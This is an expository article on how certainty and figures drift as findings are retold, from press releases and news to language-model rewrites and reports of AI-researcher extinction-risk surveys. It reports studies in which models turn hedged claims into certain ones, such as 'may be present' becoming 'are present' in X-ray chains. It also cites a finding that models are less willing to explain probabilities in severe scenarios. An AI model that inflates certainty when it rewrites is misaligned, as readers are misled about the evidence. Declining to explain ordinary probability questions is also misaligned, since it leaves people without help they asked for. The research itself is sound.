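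Workers who scored well on a quiz about the topic lost fewer facts when they summarised the original abstract. But their knowledge made no clear difference to how many facts survived in the chains, where even an expert can't restore what someone earlier has cut.

A chain of summaries can also preserve facts well when each worker starts from a good summary. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues picked the best summary at each step and examined what the next worker wrote from it. These new summaries preserved most kinds of fact as well as or better than summaries written directly from the abstract, presumably because 500 plain characters are easier to work from than 2,000 full of jargon. The exceptions included the conclusion, which was preserved less well. Among summaries of similar quality, those that kept more of the abstract's key terms and figures also lost less in later steps. This favours copying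 a figure over paraphrasing it, although the researchers caution that shared key terms are only a rough sign of copying.

People can also miscopy a number, as one worker did in changing 173,141 women to 173,131. The researchers had trouble deciding how to score a summary that changed 1,067 participants to "a thousand", because it kept the order of magnitude but not the number. That rounding is fair for most purposes, but rounding a 1.4% risk to 1% would understate it by more than a quarter.

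### From paper to press release to news story

Science news usually goes through a chain of this kind, from a paper to a press release to a story. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recall the 2006 results of a large trial in which women aged 50 to 79 ate less fat and more fruit, vegetables and grains. The trial found little effect on certain diseases, and the researchers reported this cautiously. Successive press releases and stories left out the caveats and the benefits the trial found, until much of the coverage reported that diet had little to do with health.

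Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories about them, to find out where exaggeration enters. According to *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, a later analysis that restates the results, 33% of the press releases exaggerated by making a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When the press release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 82% that were accurate when the press release was accurate.

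These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the causal claims grew between paper and newspaper. If both kinds of press release led to equally many stories, the share of stories with exaggerated claims was

0.33 × 0.81 + 0.67 × 0.18 ≈ 0.39,

or about 39%. Roughly two-thirds of those stories followed a press release that had already exaggerated, so in most cases the journalist had repeated the stronger claim instead of inventing it. The assumption of equal coverage is reasonable, because exaggerated releases in the 2014 sample did not get more news coverage, as Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) note in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. That finding is also awkward for any press officer who thinks overstatement is the price of attention.

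Exaggerated press releases and exaggerated news stories tend to go together, but the press releases may not be the cause, since some findings may be prone to exaggeration by everyone who writes about them. Researchers found the same correlation with press releases from leading journals and from Dutch universities. In a 2019 replication, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases: a replication study*, 49% of the news stories (plus or minus about 12 points) used stronger causal language than the paper. Among stories that followed an exaggerated press release, 82% did.

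The pattern for advice to readers was different in the replication. In 55% of the stories, the advice was missing from the paper or stronger than the paper's. The share was 49% when the press release exaggerated the advice and 60% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Journalists may add their own advice because a health story without any can seem unfinished.

Some papers already overstate the evidence for a causal relation. Reviewers examined the 50 health articles shared most online and judged that 34% of the studies and 48% of the media articles about them did so. Comparing a news story only with its paper would miss any overstatement that was already in the paper.

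All these counts separate stories that went further than the paper from stories that didn't. The second group includes both stories that kept the paper's degree of certainty and stories that reduced it. About 61% of the stories in Sumner and colleagues' sample therefore either kept the causal claim as it was or weakened it, in unknown proportions. Some may well have weakened it, since Graeber and colleagues' retellers made well-supported forecasts sound less certain, and a journalist who adds "some scientists believe" to an established result does much the same.

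The British counts also cover causal claims, not probabilities, so they can't confirm that the two are treated alike. Press releases and news stories probably do treat them in similar ways, because shortening and the wish for a clear message affect both.

Press officers do seem able to change their habits. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, a follow-up to the 2014 work, reports an improvement. The researchers had shared their results with press officers, many of whom welcomed them, but the improvement could have other causes. The researchers believe most exaggeration is accidental and comes from trying to be impactful, clear and accessible in very little space.

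## How language models change certainty when they rewrite text

Language models now do some of the retelling that press officers and journalists used to do alone. These models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting one piece at a time. People use them to summarise reports, put technical prose into plain words and answer questions they would once have typed into a search engine. Each use can be a link in a retelling chain. Ruth Haas's blackout estimate could pass through a model three times before it reached a reader. An official asks for a summary of her report, a reporter pastes the summary into a chatbot to draft a news item, and a reader searches for the story and gets a few machine-written lines about it.

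Experiments on human retelling need hundreds of volunteers, whereas a researcher can have a model rewrite the same sentence as often as the budget allows. The drawback is that another model usually scores the rewrites.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether models keep the certainty of a text when they only have to reword it. Let c(x) stand for how certain a text *x* sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. If x_o is the original and x_M is the model's version, the change in certainty is

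δ(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) − c(x_o).

A positive δ means that the new version sounds more certain, which is certainty inflation. The researchers' main measure, certainty distortion (CD), is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero:

CD = (rewrites with δ > 0 + rewrites with δ < 0) / all rewrites.

The measure counts changes in both directions and ignores their size. It covers wording in general, not just probability, so it counts a change from "may cause" to "causes" and one from "we show" to "our analysis proves".

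Because c(x) can't be observed directly, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts. They labeled the texts A and B without indicating which was the original, and GPT-5.4 mini chose one of five answers from "clearly A" to "clearly B", with "no clear difference" in the middle. The researchers asked twice, swapping the order, and counted the pair as unchanged if the two answers favored different texts. This happened for 7% to 18% of the science sentences, depending on the model and task.

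They also had 129 people judge 240 of the pairs. These people agreed only a little, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On average, one person's judgments had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the average of everyone else's, compared with 0.47 for the model's. The model is therefore a better guide to the typical reader's judgment than a single reader picked at random. But if it finds a change in half of the rewrites, many readers would see no change in some of those sentences, and a few would see the opposite change.

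### Rewriting science and medicine

Belem and colleagues used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They chose half of the X-ray sentences for expressing uncertainty. Five models paraphrased each scientific finding and also rewrote it as if reporting it in *The New York Times*. The models paraphrased each X-ray sentence and also rewrote it in plain language for a patient. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty of the original.

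| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Much of the difference between models in the news column comes from how closely they followed the source. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' voice and verbs. Given a sentence in which studies "provide evidence that" a treatment can help wounds regrow tissue, GPT-5.4 nano kept those words, while Claude Haiku wrote "Scientists have discovered".

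Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often on science, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on the X-ray sentences. The tendency to raise certainty could be partly mechanical, because a heavily hedged sentence has more room to become certain than to become vaguer. The researchers therefore compared the least certain quarter of the source sentences with the most certain quarter. On science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences more certain, but made only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones less certain. Claude Haiku and Gemini made about a fifth of the most certain sentences more certain still.

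The paper's abstract says "up to 75%" of outputs changed, but that is one model's figure on one task and includes the slightest changes. When the researchers counted only the pairs that the judge called "clearly" different, the share in the news task fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Retelling the finding as "AI distorts three-quarters of what it rewrites" repeats the mistake of a reporter who quotes only the top of a range. Clear changes were still upward more often than downward in four of the five models, so the direction doesn't depend on the threshold.

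Shortening explains some of the inflation, since hedges are easy to cut, and shorter rewrites raised certainty more often. But the news task still raised certainty more than paraphrasing did after the researchers controlled for length. Among news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models raised certainty about 45% to 55% of the time.

Larger models distorted certainty less in some model families. In the news task, certainty distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Opus 4.7. But distortion was 46.1% for the full GPT-5.4, slightly worse than for the nano version. Larger models were not consistently better at paraphrasing X-ray sentences. Randomness in word choice did not cause the distortion, because distortion increased when the models always chose the most likely next word.

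The models changed the certainty of a smaller share of claims when they rewrote whole documents. When they paraphrased 500 academic abstracts or summarised them in one sentence, they altered the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that appeared in both versions, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. For full X-ray reports, the share was 2% to 5%. Rewriting whole documents is closer to how people use the models, but the researchers had not checked this version of the judge against independent human ratings.

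### Are journalists any better?

The scientific findings came from a dataset that pairs each finding with a sentence from a real news story. Belem and colleagues ran their judge on those pairs and found a change in certainty in 23.9%, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models' news rewrites. This gap may not mean that journalists are two or three times as faithful as the models.

The comparison can't support that conclusion, as the researchers warn. The journalists wrote for their own readers and could draw on the whole paper and perhaps an interview, while the models had one sentence and an instruction to change its style. The choice of pairs probably also favours the journalists. The researchers kept only news sentences that human raters had scored as reporting the same finding as the paper, and a sentence that differed a lot from its source would be less likely to score well. They counted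 every model rewrite, however much it differed from the original. A fair test would give people and models the same sentence and instructions.

The 23.9% figure also isn't evidence that journalists have improved, because it measures something different from the British research on exaggerated health news, which counted stronger causal claims.

### Asking the model to be careful

Belem and colleagues tested whether instructions could reduce distortion on the science tasks. They told the models to preserve the meaning, then also to add nothing unsupported, and finally also to keep the certainty of the original. With all three instructions, average distortion across the models fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites.

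Without the instruction about certainty, models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. With it, they did both about equally often. This helps someone who reads hundreds of summaries, because the errors no longer lean toward greater certainty, but it does little for someone who reads only one, since about four in ten rewrites still differed from their source.

To look for a cause, the researchers asked each model how far it agreed with each scientific claim. They found almost no relation between the answer and how the model later changed the claim's certainty. Models may instead have picked up the confident style of science journalism from their training text, or the later stage of training, which uses people's ratings to shape a model's answers, may reward decisive prose.

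### Five rewrites in a row

Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence and then its own paraphrases, for up to five steps, and compared every version with the original. With scientific findings, most of the change came at the first step, but with X-ray sentences, certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised it in 20% of the X-ray sentences after one step and in 40% after five. The share of X-ray sentences that sounded less certain than the original stayed below 15% for four of the five models.

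One chain of rewrites began with "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). The wording later changed to "may be present" and then to "are present". A reader who compared neighbouring versions might have accepted each change, even though together they turned a possibility into a diagnosis.

As with human retellers, certainty keeps drifting along a chain only if the phrase changes, and an instruction to paraphrase makes a change likely at every step. The X-ray sentences also had more hedging to lose, with 4.84 hedging words per 100, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. The researchers suggest this as a possible reason for the difference but have not proven it.

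The rise from 20% to 40% is slower than it would have been if each step had made a fifth of the remaining sentences more certain. In that case, the share after five steps would have been 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Presumably many sentences, such as "The right lung is clear", were already hard to make more certain. The researchers deliberately picked uncertain sentences for half of the sample, so the rise would probably be smaller in a chain that started from ordinary X-ray reports and larger in one that started only from hedged sentences.

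### A hundred messages between models

*Lost Before Translation* describes much longer chains, in which Gemini 3.0 Flash received a text with the instruction to "share the important parts" with the next AI agent. Another copy of the model did the same with the result, and so on for 100 steps. The researchers repeated each chain 100 times.

One starting text was an invented 195-word news story about a city council voting to renovate three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details in it, and on average fewer than nine survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. By the end the story was about 50 words long.

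| Kind of detail | Survival after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Name of the city | 100% |
| Sums of money, quantities | More than half |
| Name of the council | 50% |
| Dates | 35% |
| Result of the vote | 30% |
| People's names | Between a quarter and a half |
| Percentages, quotations, hedges, claims | Less than a quarter |

Hedges and claims had a half-life of one step, meaning that half of them were lost after one retelling. Percentages and quotations lasted one to three steps. A final instruction to write the story up for a human reader did not restore any of the lost material.

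The researchers describe the loss of hedges as certainty inflation, but their count can't quite establish that. The story had only two hedges, one of them in a councillor's warning that the budget was "likely to increase". A model that changes this to "the budget will increase" has made the claim more certain. But claims disappeared as fast as hedges, so many versions must have dropped the whole warning.

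Category averages also hide differences between individual facts. About 200 people read either the original story or a version from the end of a chain. Those who read the relayed version scored 42% on four factual questions, compared with 81% for those who read the original. Yet 88% of the relayed version's readers knew what share of residents supported the renovation, although percentages were supposedly among the first details to disappear. The most likely explanation is that the most important of the story's four percentages (62% in favour) often survived while the other three disappeared, which by itself would leave the category's survival rate at just under a quarter. Only 2% of readers could give the number of new jobs, although it belonged to a category that mostly survived.

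A figure is more likely to survive repeated summarizing if it is central to the text than if it is mentioned in passing. A report about Haas's estimate might well keep "5% to 10%" through many summaries. If a long report on the power grid mentioned her estimate once, the number would probably be gone by the second or third.

Information about who holds a view seems to be lost just as easily. Another text presented three positions on data privacy, each as a view that some people hold. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three was still recognisable on average, and the chains increasingly presented the subject as a framework with numbered parts. A disagreement between experts could end up as a list of "key considerations" attributed to nobody.

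### Convergence on moderate confidence

In a further experiment in *Lost Before Translation*, the researchers wrote ten versions of a short text on artificial sweeteners and weight. The facts were the same in each, but the tone ranged from "speculative" and "tentative" to "biological certainty" and "mathematical fact". On a scale from 0 (extremely hedged) to 10 (extremely assertive), the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten were within about 0.6 points of each other, around 4.4. The hedged versions had gained up to 1.8 points, and the assertive ones had lost up to 2.6.

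Readers trusted the texts more after they had been relayed. They rated the confidence of both the hedged and the assertive text as more appropriate after 100 steps than before, with the hedged text rising from 3.72 to 4.74 on a seven-point scale. They were also a full point more willing to share the hedged text after the chain had made it sound more certain. This fits Liu and Fox Tree's finding that people are reluctant to repeat hedged information. A model that removes a hedge may therefore make a claim sound more certain and also help it spread.

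Both papers found that hedged texts sound more certain after models rewrite them, but they differ on confident texts. Belem and colleagues found that models mostly raise certainty, while in the sweetener chains confident texts lost more certainty than hedged ones gained. Even so, Belem and colleagues' models lowered the certainty of many of the most certain science sentences.

Several differences between the experiments could account for the rest:

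- The assertive sweetener texts were caricatures. Any sensible rewrite would tone down "mathematical fact". The most certain sentences in the other study were mostly plain reports of measurements, with no exaggeration to remove.
- One task asked for the important parts and the text shrank to fit, while the other asked for the same content in new words.
- The sweetener study took the average of a score, and Belem and colleagues counted changes. If a model makes eight sentences slightly more certain and two much less certain, the count shows inflation four times as often as deflation, but the average may fall.
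- The chains differed in length, 100 steps against five, and the longer experiment used only one model.

The choice of model probably does not fully explain the difference, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same family as the model in the long chains, raised certainty more often than it lowered it in Belem and colleagues' tests. Running the same texts through both set-ups would settle the question. Until someone does, the safest prediction for an estimate with caveats, like Haas's, is the one both papers support.

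In a third study, *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a small model summarise the transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos, 64 of them misleading. The summaries had a smaller share of tentative words than the transcripts, but also a smaller share of words expressing certainty. They also had less emotion and less of the hesitation of ordinary speech, while institutional and technical terms stood out more.

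The change greatly affected how another model labelled the videos as true or false. It mistook one of the 64 misleading videos for a sound one when given full transcripts, but 32 when given summaries. One author assigned all the labels and the sample included only ten sound videos, so the exact rates are uncertain, but labelling is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The result suggests that a summary can make a claim more believable without making its wording more certain, which a measure based only on hedges and boosters would miss.

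### What number a model attaches to a phrase

Language models also turn probability phrases into numbers and back, for instance when someone asks a chatbot how likely an "unlikely" side effect is. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models for a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 phrases, ten times per phrase. They compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages of the numbers people gave.

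The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did and gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" the expected values. Their estimates for the other phrases tended to be somewhat higher than people's. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. The models' estimates for "possible" also varied the most, both between models and between repeated attempts by the same model.

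The size of that gap depends on which studies are used for comparison, because 51% would be close to the 40% to 50% that others usually report. The 51% figure also suits only readers who take "possible" to mean a middling chance. If someone writes that a disaster is "possible" and means only that nobody can rule it out, a model could turn that into a chance of about one in two.

The probabilities that models assign to opposite words add up closer to 100% than people's do. In Mosteller and Youtz's data, the averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, while the models' averages add up to about 96%. When a model rewrites a claim to describe the opposite outcome, its own estimate of the probability therefore changes less than a person's would, though the new wording can still change a human reader's estimate.

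Petridis and colleagues warn that if a model attaches a higher number to a phrase like "unlikely" than people do, a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will infer a smaller risk than the model's own estimate. They found borderline evidence that the upward shift is about two points larger for negative phrases than for positive ones, but this difference disappeared when the models had to explain their answers.

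Asking for explanations made most models' estimates more consistent across attempts but no closer to people's. It also led a few models to make mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reasoned its way to the wrong end of the scale and gave high numbers for "impossible", and one open model estimated the probability that anyone would type the question.

These results look better than those from a few years ago. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the 123 people in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey. GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's on 11 of the 17 phrases, and GPT-4's on 12. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points away from the human median, but GPT-4 matched people on "almost certain" and "about even". The two studies used different human figures and different tests, so we can't tell from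 them how much the models have improved.

Tang and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied far less than people's. For some phrases, every answer was the same number. So a model can match the human average for "unlikely" exactly and still mislead someone who asks what the word means, because its answer doesn't show how widely readers differ.

Models also gave the same probability phrase a higher number when it came with a statement they rated as true, according to earlier work by Belem and others that Petridis and colleagues cite. The effect was much larger than in people. In the later rewriting study, by contrast, a model's assessment of a claim did not predict how it changed the claim's certainty. Perhaps that assessment affects the numbers a model gives but not how it rewords a claim. If so, a model that rates AI catastrophe as far-fetched might give a lower number to an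 expert's "likely" about catastrophe than to "likely to rain".

### The round trip

Petridis and colleagues tested whether models are consistent with themselves. They drew 30 random numbers between 0 and 100, asked each model for a word or short phrase that described each number, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase stood for. They did this five times for each number. The round-trip error is the distance between the original number and the one the model gave back.

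A model's average error can be compared with two baselines. If the original numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that always answers 50 will be off by 25 points on average, so a model with a larger error does worse than one that gives the same answer every time. A model that only ever gives *k* different numbers must also make some error, even if it is perfectly consistent. If those numbers are the midpoints of *k* equal bins, each bin is 100/*k* points wide and the average error is a quarter of that width, or 25/*k*. With the seven phrases of an official scale, that would be about 3.6 points.

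| Model | Average error in points | Lowest error its vocabulary allows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 | 2.1 |

The large models came reasonably close to the limit, but four of the 19 models, all of them small, did worse than always answering 50 would have. For Mistral 7B, one of the four, the output numbers had no detectable relation to the input numbers.

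GPT-5.4 nano is near the bottom here, although it had the lowest average distortion of the five models in the main rewriting tests. A model can preserve certainty in a rewrite by keeping the author's words, even if it can't match "may" to the right number. Good performance on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of good performance on the other.

Even the best scores call for some caution with small risks. An average error of 4.5 points is minor for an estimate of 60% but could turn 1% into more than 5%, and an average over the whole scale does not show how large the errors were at the low end. The test also had each model interpret only its own phrases. In practice, one model might choose a phrase and another model or a person might interpret it, so disagreement between them would add to each one's own inconsistency.

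### Likelihood and the strength of the evidence

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) studied how language models put computer forecasts into words, a task that hospitals and forecasters might well give a chatbot. They simulated forecasts by drawing 100 probabilities from a distribution with a known centre and spread. Nine models then chose one of the seven main IPCC phrases to describe how likely the event was, and one of seven other phrases, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain", to describe how certain the forecast was. The events ranged from floods and cancer to restaurant recommendations and sightings of the northern lights.

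Models gained points for using stronger phrases for higher numbers and lost points for leaving phrases unused. For describing likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, and it chose the same phrase every time it saw the same forecast. The next best model scored 0.78, and most of the others scored much lower. For describing how certain the forecast was, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models kept choosing "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the numbers. Giving them the centre and spread directly, so that they had nothing to calculate, did not help.

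Human retellers in the voice-message experiments showed a similar pattern, passing on the level of a forecast far better than its reliability. But the test may be harsh on the models, because all the simulated forecasts were fairly tight. For an event near 50%, the standard deviation is about seven percentage points in the least certain group and under two in the most certain. A careful human analyst might also call all of those forecasts "somewhat certain". The test also penalizes unused phrases, so a model loses points for never saying "completely uncertain", even though none of the forecasts were. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the answers against the actual spread of the forecasts instead, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57, still well below its score on likelihood.

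They also compared the chosen phrases with published probability ranges. All nine models tended to choose phrases that stood for a higher probability than the forecast gave. GPT-5.4 overstated the probability by only one percentage point overall, too little to matter, though its typical error in either direction was eight points. Most of the others were off by 24 to 41 points. These were mainly small models that run on modest hardware, so the result is better evidence about cheap automated summaries than about the best commercial systems.

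The choice of event affected most models' scores, but not in a regular pattern, and high stakes did not consistently shift the phrases toward higher or lower probabilities. Severity may also affect whether a model answers at all. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jackson and others in which models were less willing to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. Someone who asks a chatbot what a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe means may therefore get less help with the number than someone who asks about a 10% chance of rain.

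## How surveys of AI researchers became headlines

Claims about what "AI researchers" think of the risk of catastrophe often trace back to AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, led by Katja Grace. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Participants gave their answers as numbers, and AI Impacts published its questions, so anyone can compare a headline with the survey behind it.

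### What AI Impacts asked

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the 2022 and 2023 surveys together in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022 they wrote to authors from two machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and 2,778 (15%) responded.

One question, the impact question, went to every participant. It concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would exist one day, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

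Three other questions were directly about catastrophe, and each participant who received one got a randomly chosen version. The general question began "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing" and ended "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question about control replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The deadline question, new in 2023, added "within the next 100 years" to the general question.

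| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| General | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Control | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Deadline | — | — | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The paper's abstract summarizes the last column as one finding, that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The 38% comes from the impact question, but the abstract omits that question's condition.

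In both years, the median answer to the control question was twice the median answer to the general question. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The two medians therefore can't both be right, although no respondent contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions.

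The gap between the medians is smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median jumps from one round number to the next. In 2023, 47% of people gave at least 10% on the general question and 51% did on the control question, a difference that chance could explain in samples of this size. The medians were still 5% and 10%, because a median reaches 10% only when at least half of the answers are 10% or higher, and the next popular answer below that is 5%.

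### The fourth survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580. The Hungarian business site Portfolio described the risk results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid").

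On the general question, the median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three direct questions, which 1,489 people answered, 51% gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

The researchers' median estimate doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, and a journalist could truthfully report that, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median doubled because four or five more researchers in every hundred answered 10% or higher. If the three direct questions from 2023 are pooled as well, about 47% gave at least 10% that year, compared with 51% in 2024. The earlier mean appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that put an adapted version of the question to an audience at Harvard.

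The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so a reader who sees the 10% in autumn 2026 may think the researchers were responding to that year's AI news. Portfolio reports both the delay and the survey team's warning that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on.

The AI Impacts website mistakenly calls the fourth survey the largest of AI researchers "conducted at the time", but the same page lists a larger one from the year before, with 2,778 respondents. The phrase was true of that 2023 survey, so someone may have copied it from there.

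### "Half of researchers" and "a 5% chance"

In 2023 two prominent critics of the AI industry said, citing the 2022 results, that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction. They were Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, and Max Tegmark, a physicist writing in Time magazine. When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results in January 2024, the news sites mostly reported the lower median, 5%. They included Gizmodo, in *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, BroBible, in *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers*, and the popular science site IFLScience. Decrypt, a technology news site, wrote that "only around 5%" of researchers saw a high chance of such an outcome.

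| Retelling | Result in the survey | Part that changed | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Tegmark: half of researchers give at least 10% to extinction | Median of 10% on the control question, 5% on the general one | Event | Too high |
| Gizmodo: 5% chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity | Median of 5% on the general question, 10% on the control one | Event, whose estimate | Too high for extinction alone, too low for loss of control |
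| BroBible: over 1,500 researchers say 5% | 58% gave at least 5% on the impact question | Event, number | Too low for most of those researchers, too high for extinction alone |
| IFLScience: mean of 5% | Median of 5%, mean of 16.2% | Number | Too low |
| Decrypt: around 5% of researchers see a high chance | Median of 5%; 38% to 51% gave at least 10% | Number, which became a share of people | Too low |

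"Half give at least 10%" is a good way to put a median of 10% into words. The weakness in Harris and Tegmark's version is the choice of question. Their figure matches the control question, which 162 people answered in 2022, while the median for the general question was 5%. They were still close on how many researchers were worried, since 48% of the 559 answers to that year's impact question gave at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes. The bigger change is that "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" became "extinction", which can be no more probable.

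Gizmodo made that change too, and also mixed two questions. Its opening sentence is about AI that "will become uncontrollable", the subject of the control question, but the 5% is the median answer to the general question. The headline's "Researchers say there's a 5% chance" also sounds as if the researchers had agreed on that figure, when nearly half of those who answered the general question had put the probability at 10% or more.

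BroBible's "over 1,500" doesn't match the survey's 2,778 participants and probably comes from the impact question. Of the 2,704 people who answered it, 58% (about 1,570) thought extremely bad outcomes were at least 5% likely. If that is the source, BroBible dropped the words "at least" and reported 5%, the lowest estimate in that group, as everyone's estimate.

IFLScience reported the whole event, including disempowerment, but mistakenly called the 5% median a mean. The true mean was more than three times as high. Most readers probably take either term to mean the typical answer, in which case the error did little harm. It matters more to someone who later compares the 5% with another survey's mean.

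### How a median became a share of people

Decrypt made a different kind of mistake by changing what the percentage counts. The 2023 median of 5% on the general question was the middle researcher's estimate. About half of the respondents therefore gave 5% or more, but the median doesn't show how high their estimates went.

A median doesn't show how many people gave high estimates. If everybody in one group puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and in another group 51 people say 5% and 49 say 90%, both medians are 5%. But nobody in the first group sees a high chance of catastrophe, while almost half of the second group does. The median alone is therefore not enough to work out what share of researchers are worried.

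To find the share of researchers who gave a high estimate, a reporter has to choose a cut-off and count the people above it. If 10% is high, the 2023 share is between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, or roughly eight to ten times Decrypt's figure. If 25% is high, the share in the fourth survey is 26%. Only a much higher cut-off could bring the share down to about 5%, and the median still wouldn't measure it.

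"Only" makes the error worse by directing attention to the researchers who are not worried, just as "unlikely" directs attention to an event not happening. A reader comes away thinking that concern about catastrophe is a fringe view in the field, whereas most respondents gave catastrophe at least one chance in twenty.

The mistake is easy to make because a sentence about a survey of estimates often needs two figures, a share of people and a probability. In "half of researchers give at least 10%", "half" is the share of researchers and "10%" is the probability. Someone shortening that sentence will be tempted to keep one figure and attach it to whichever noun is left.

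### Retellings that kept the estimate

Accurate versions didn't need more space. TIME wrote in its own news report on the 2023 survey that a majority of respondents saw "an at least 5% chance of causing human extinction or similarly severe outcomes". The full sentence has 20 words, and BroBible's has 24. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article about the fourth survey and warnings from AI company staff, includes the mean, the median, the number of answers, the response rate and the disempowerment clause.

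DailyAI reported that 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more that advanced AI "could lead to" something as bad as extinction. The figures are right, but "could" doesn't belong next to a probability. Most readers will probably ignore it. Taken literally, though, it means these respondents saw at least a 10% chance that catastrophe is possible, which is a much weaker claim than at least a 10% chance that it will happen.

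DailyAI also reproduced AI Impacts' announcement on X, which said that about a third to a half of researchers "give over 10%". The abstract says "at least 10%", and the paper itself says "greater than 10%" in one place. Only "at least" can be right. If 51% of people had answered the control question with more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%, but it was exactly 10%. The difference matters because 10% is a round number that many people must have chosen. A reporter who copied the announcement accurately would have repeated a slightly inflated claim made by the people who ran the survey.

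*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the general question. Their median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among the AI researchers. Someone who asks a chatbot for the risk will therefore probably get a number near the human median of 2024, with little sign of how much people disagree. The models may be repeating a figure common in their training text, although their agreement does not prove this.

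### Did too few people answer?

Critics have objected that only a small part of the sample answered any one question about extinction. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it assigned the versions at random so that it could ask more questions without lengthening the survey. In 2023, 95% of participants answered one of the three direct questions and 97% answered the impact question.

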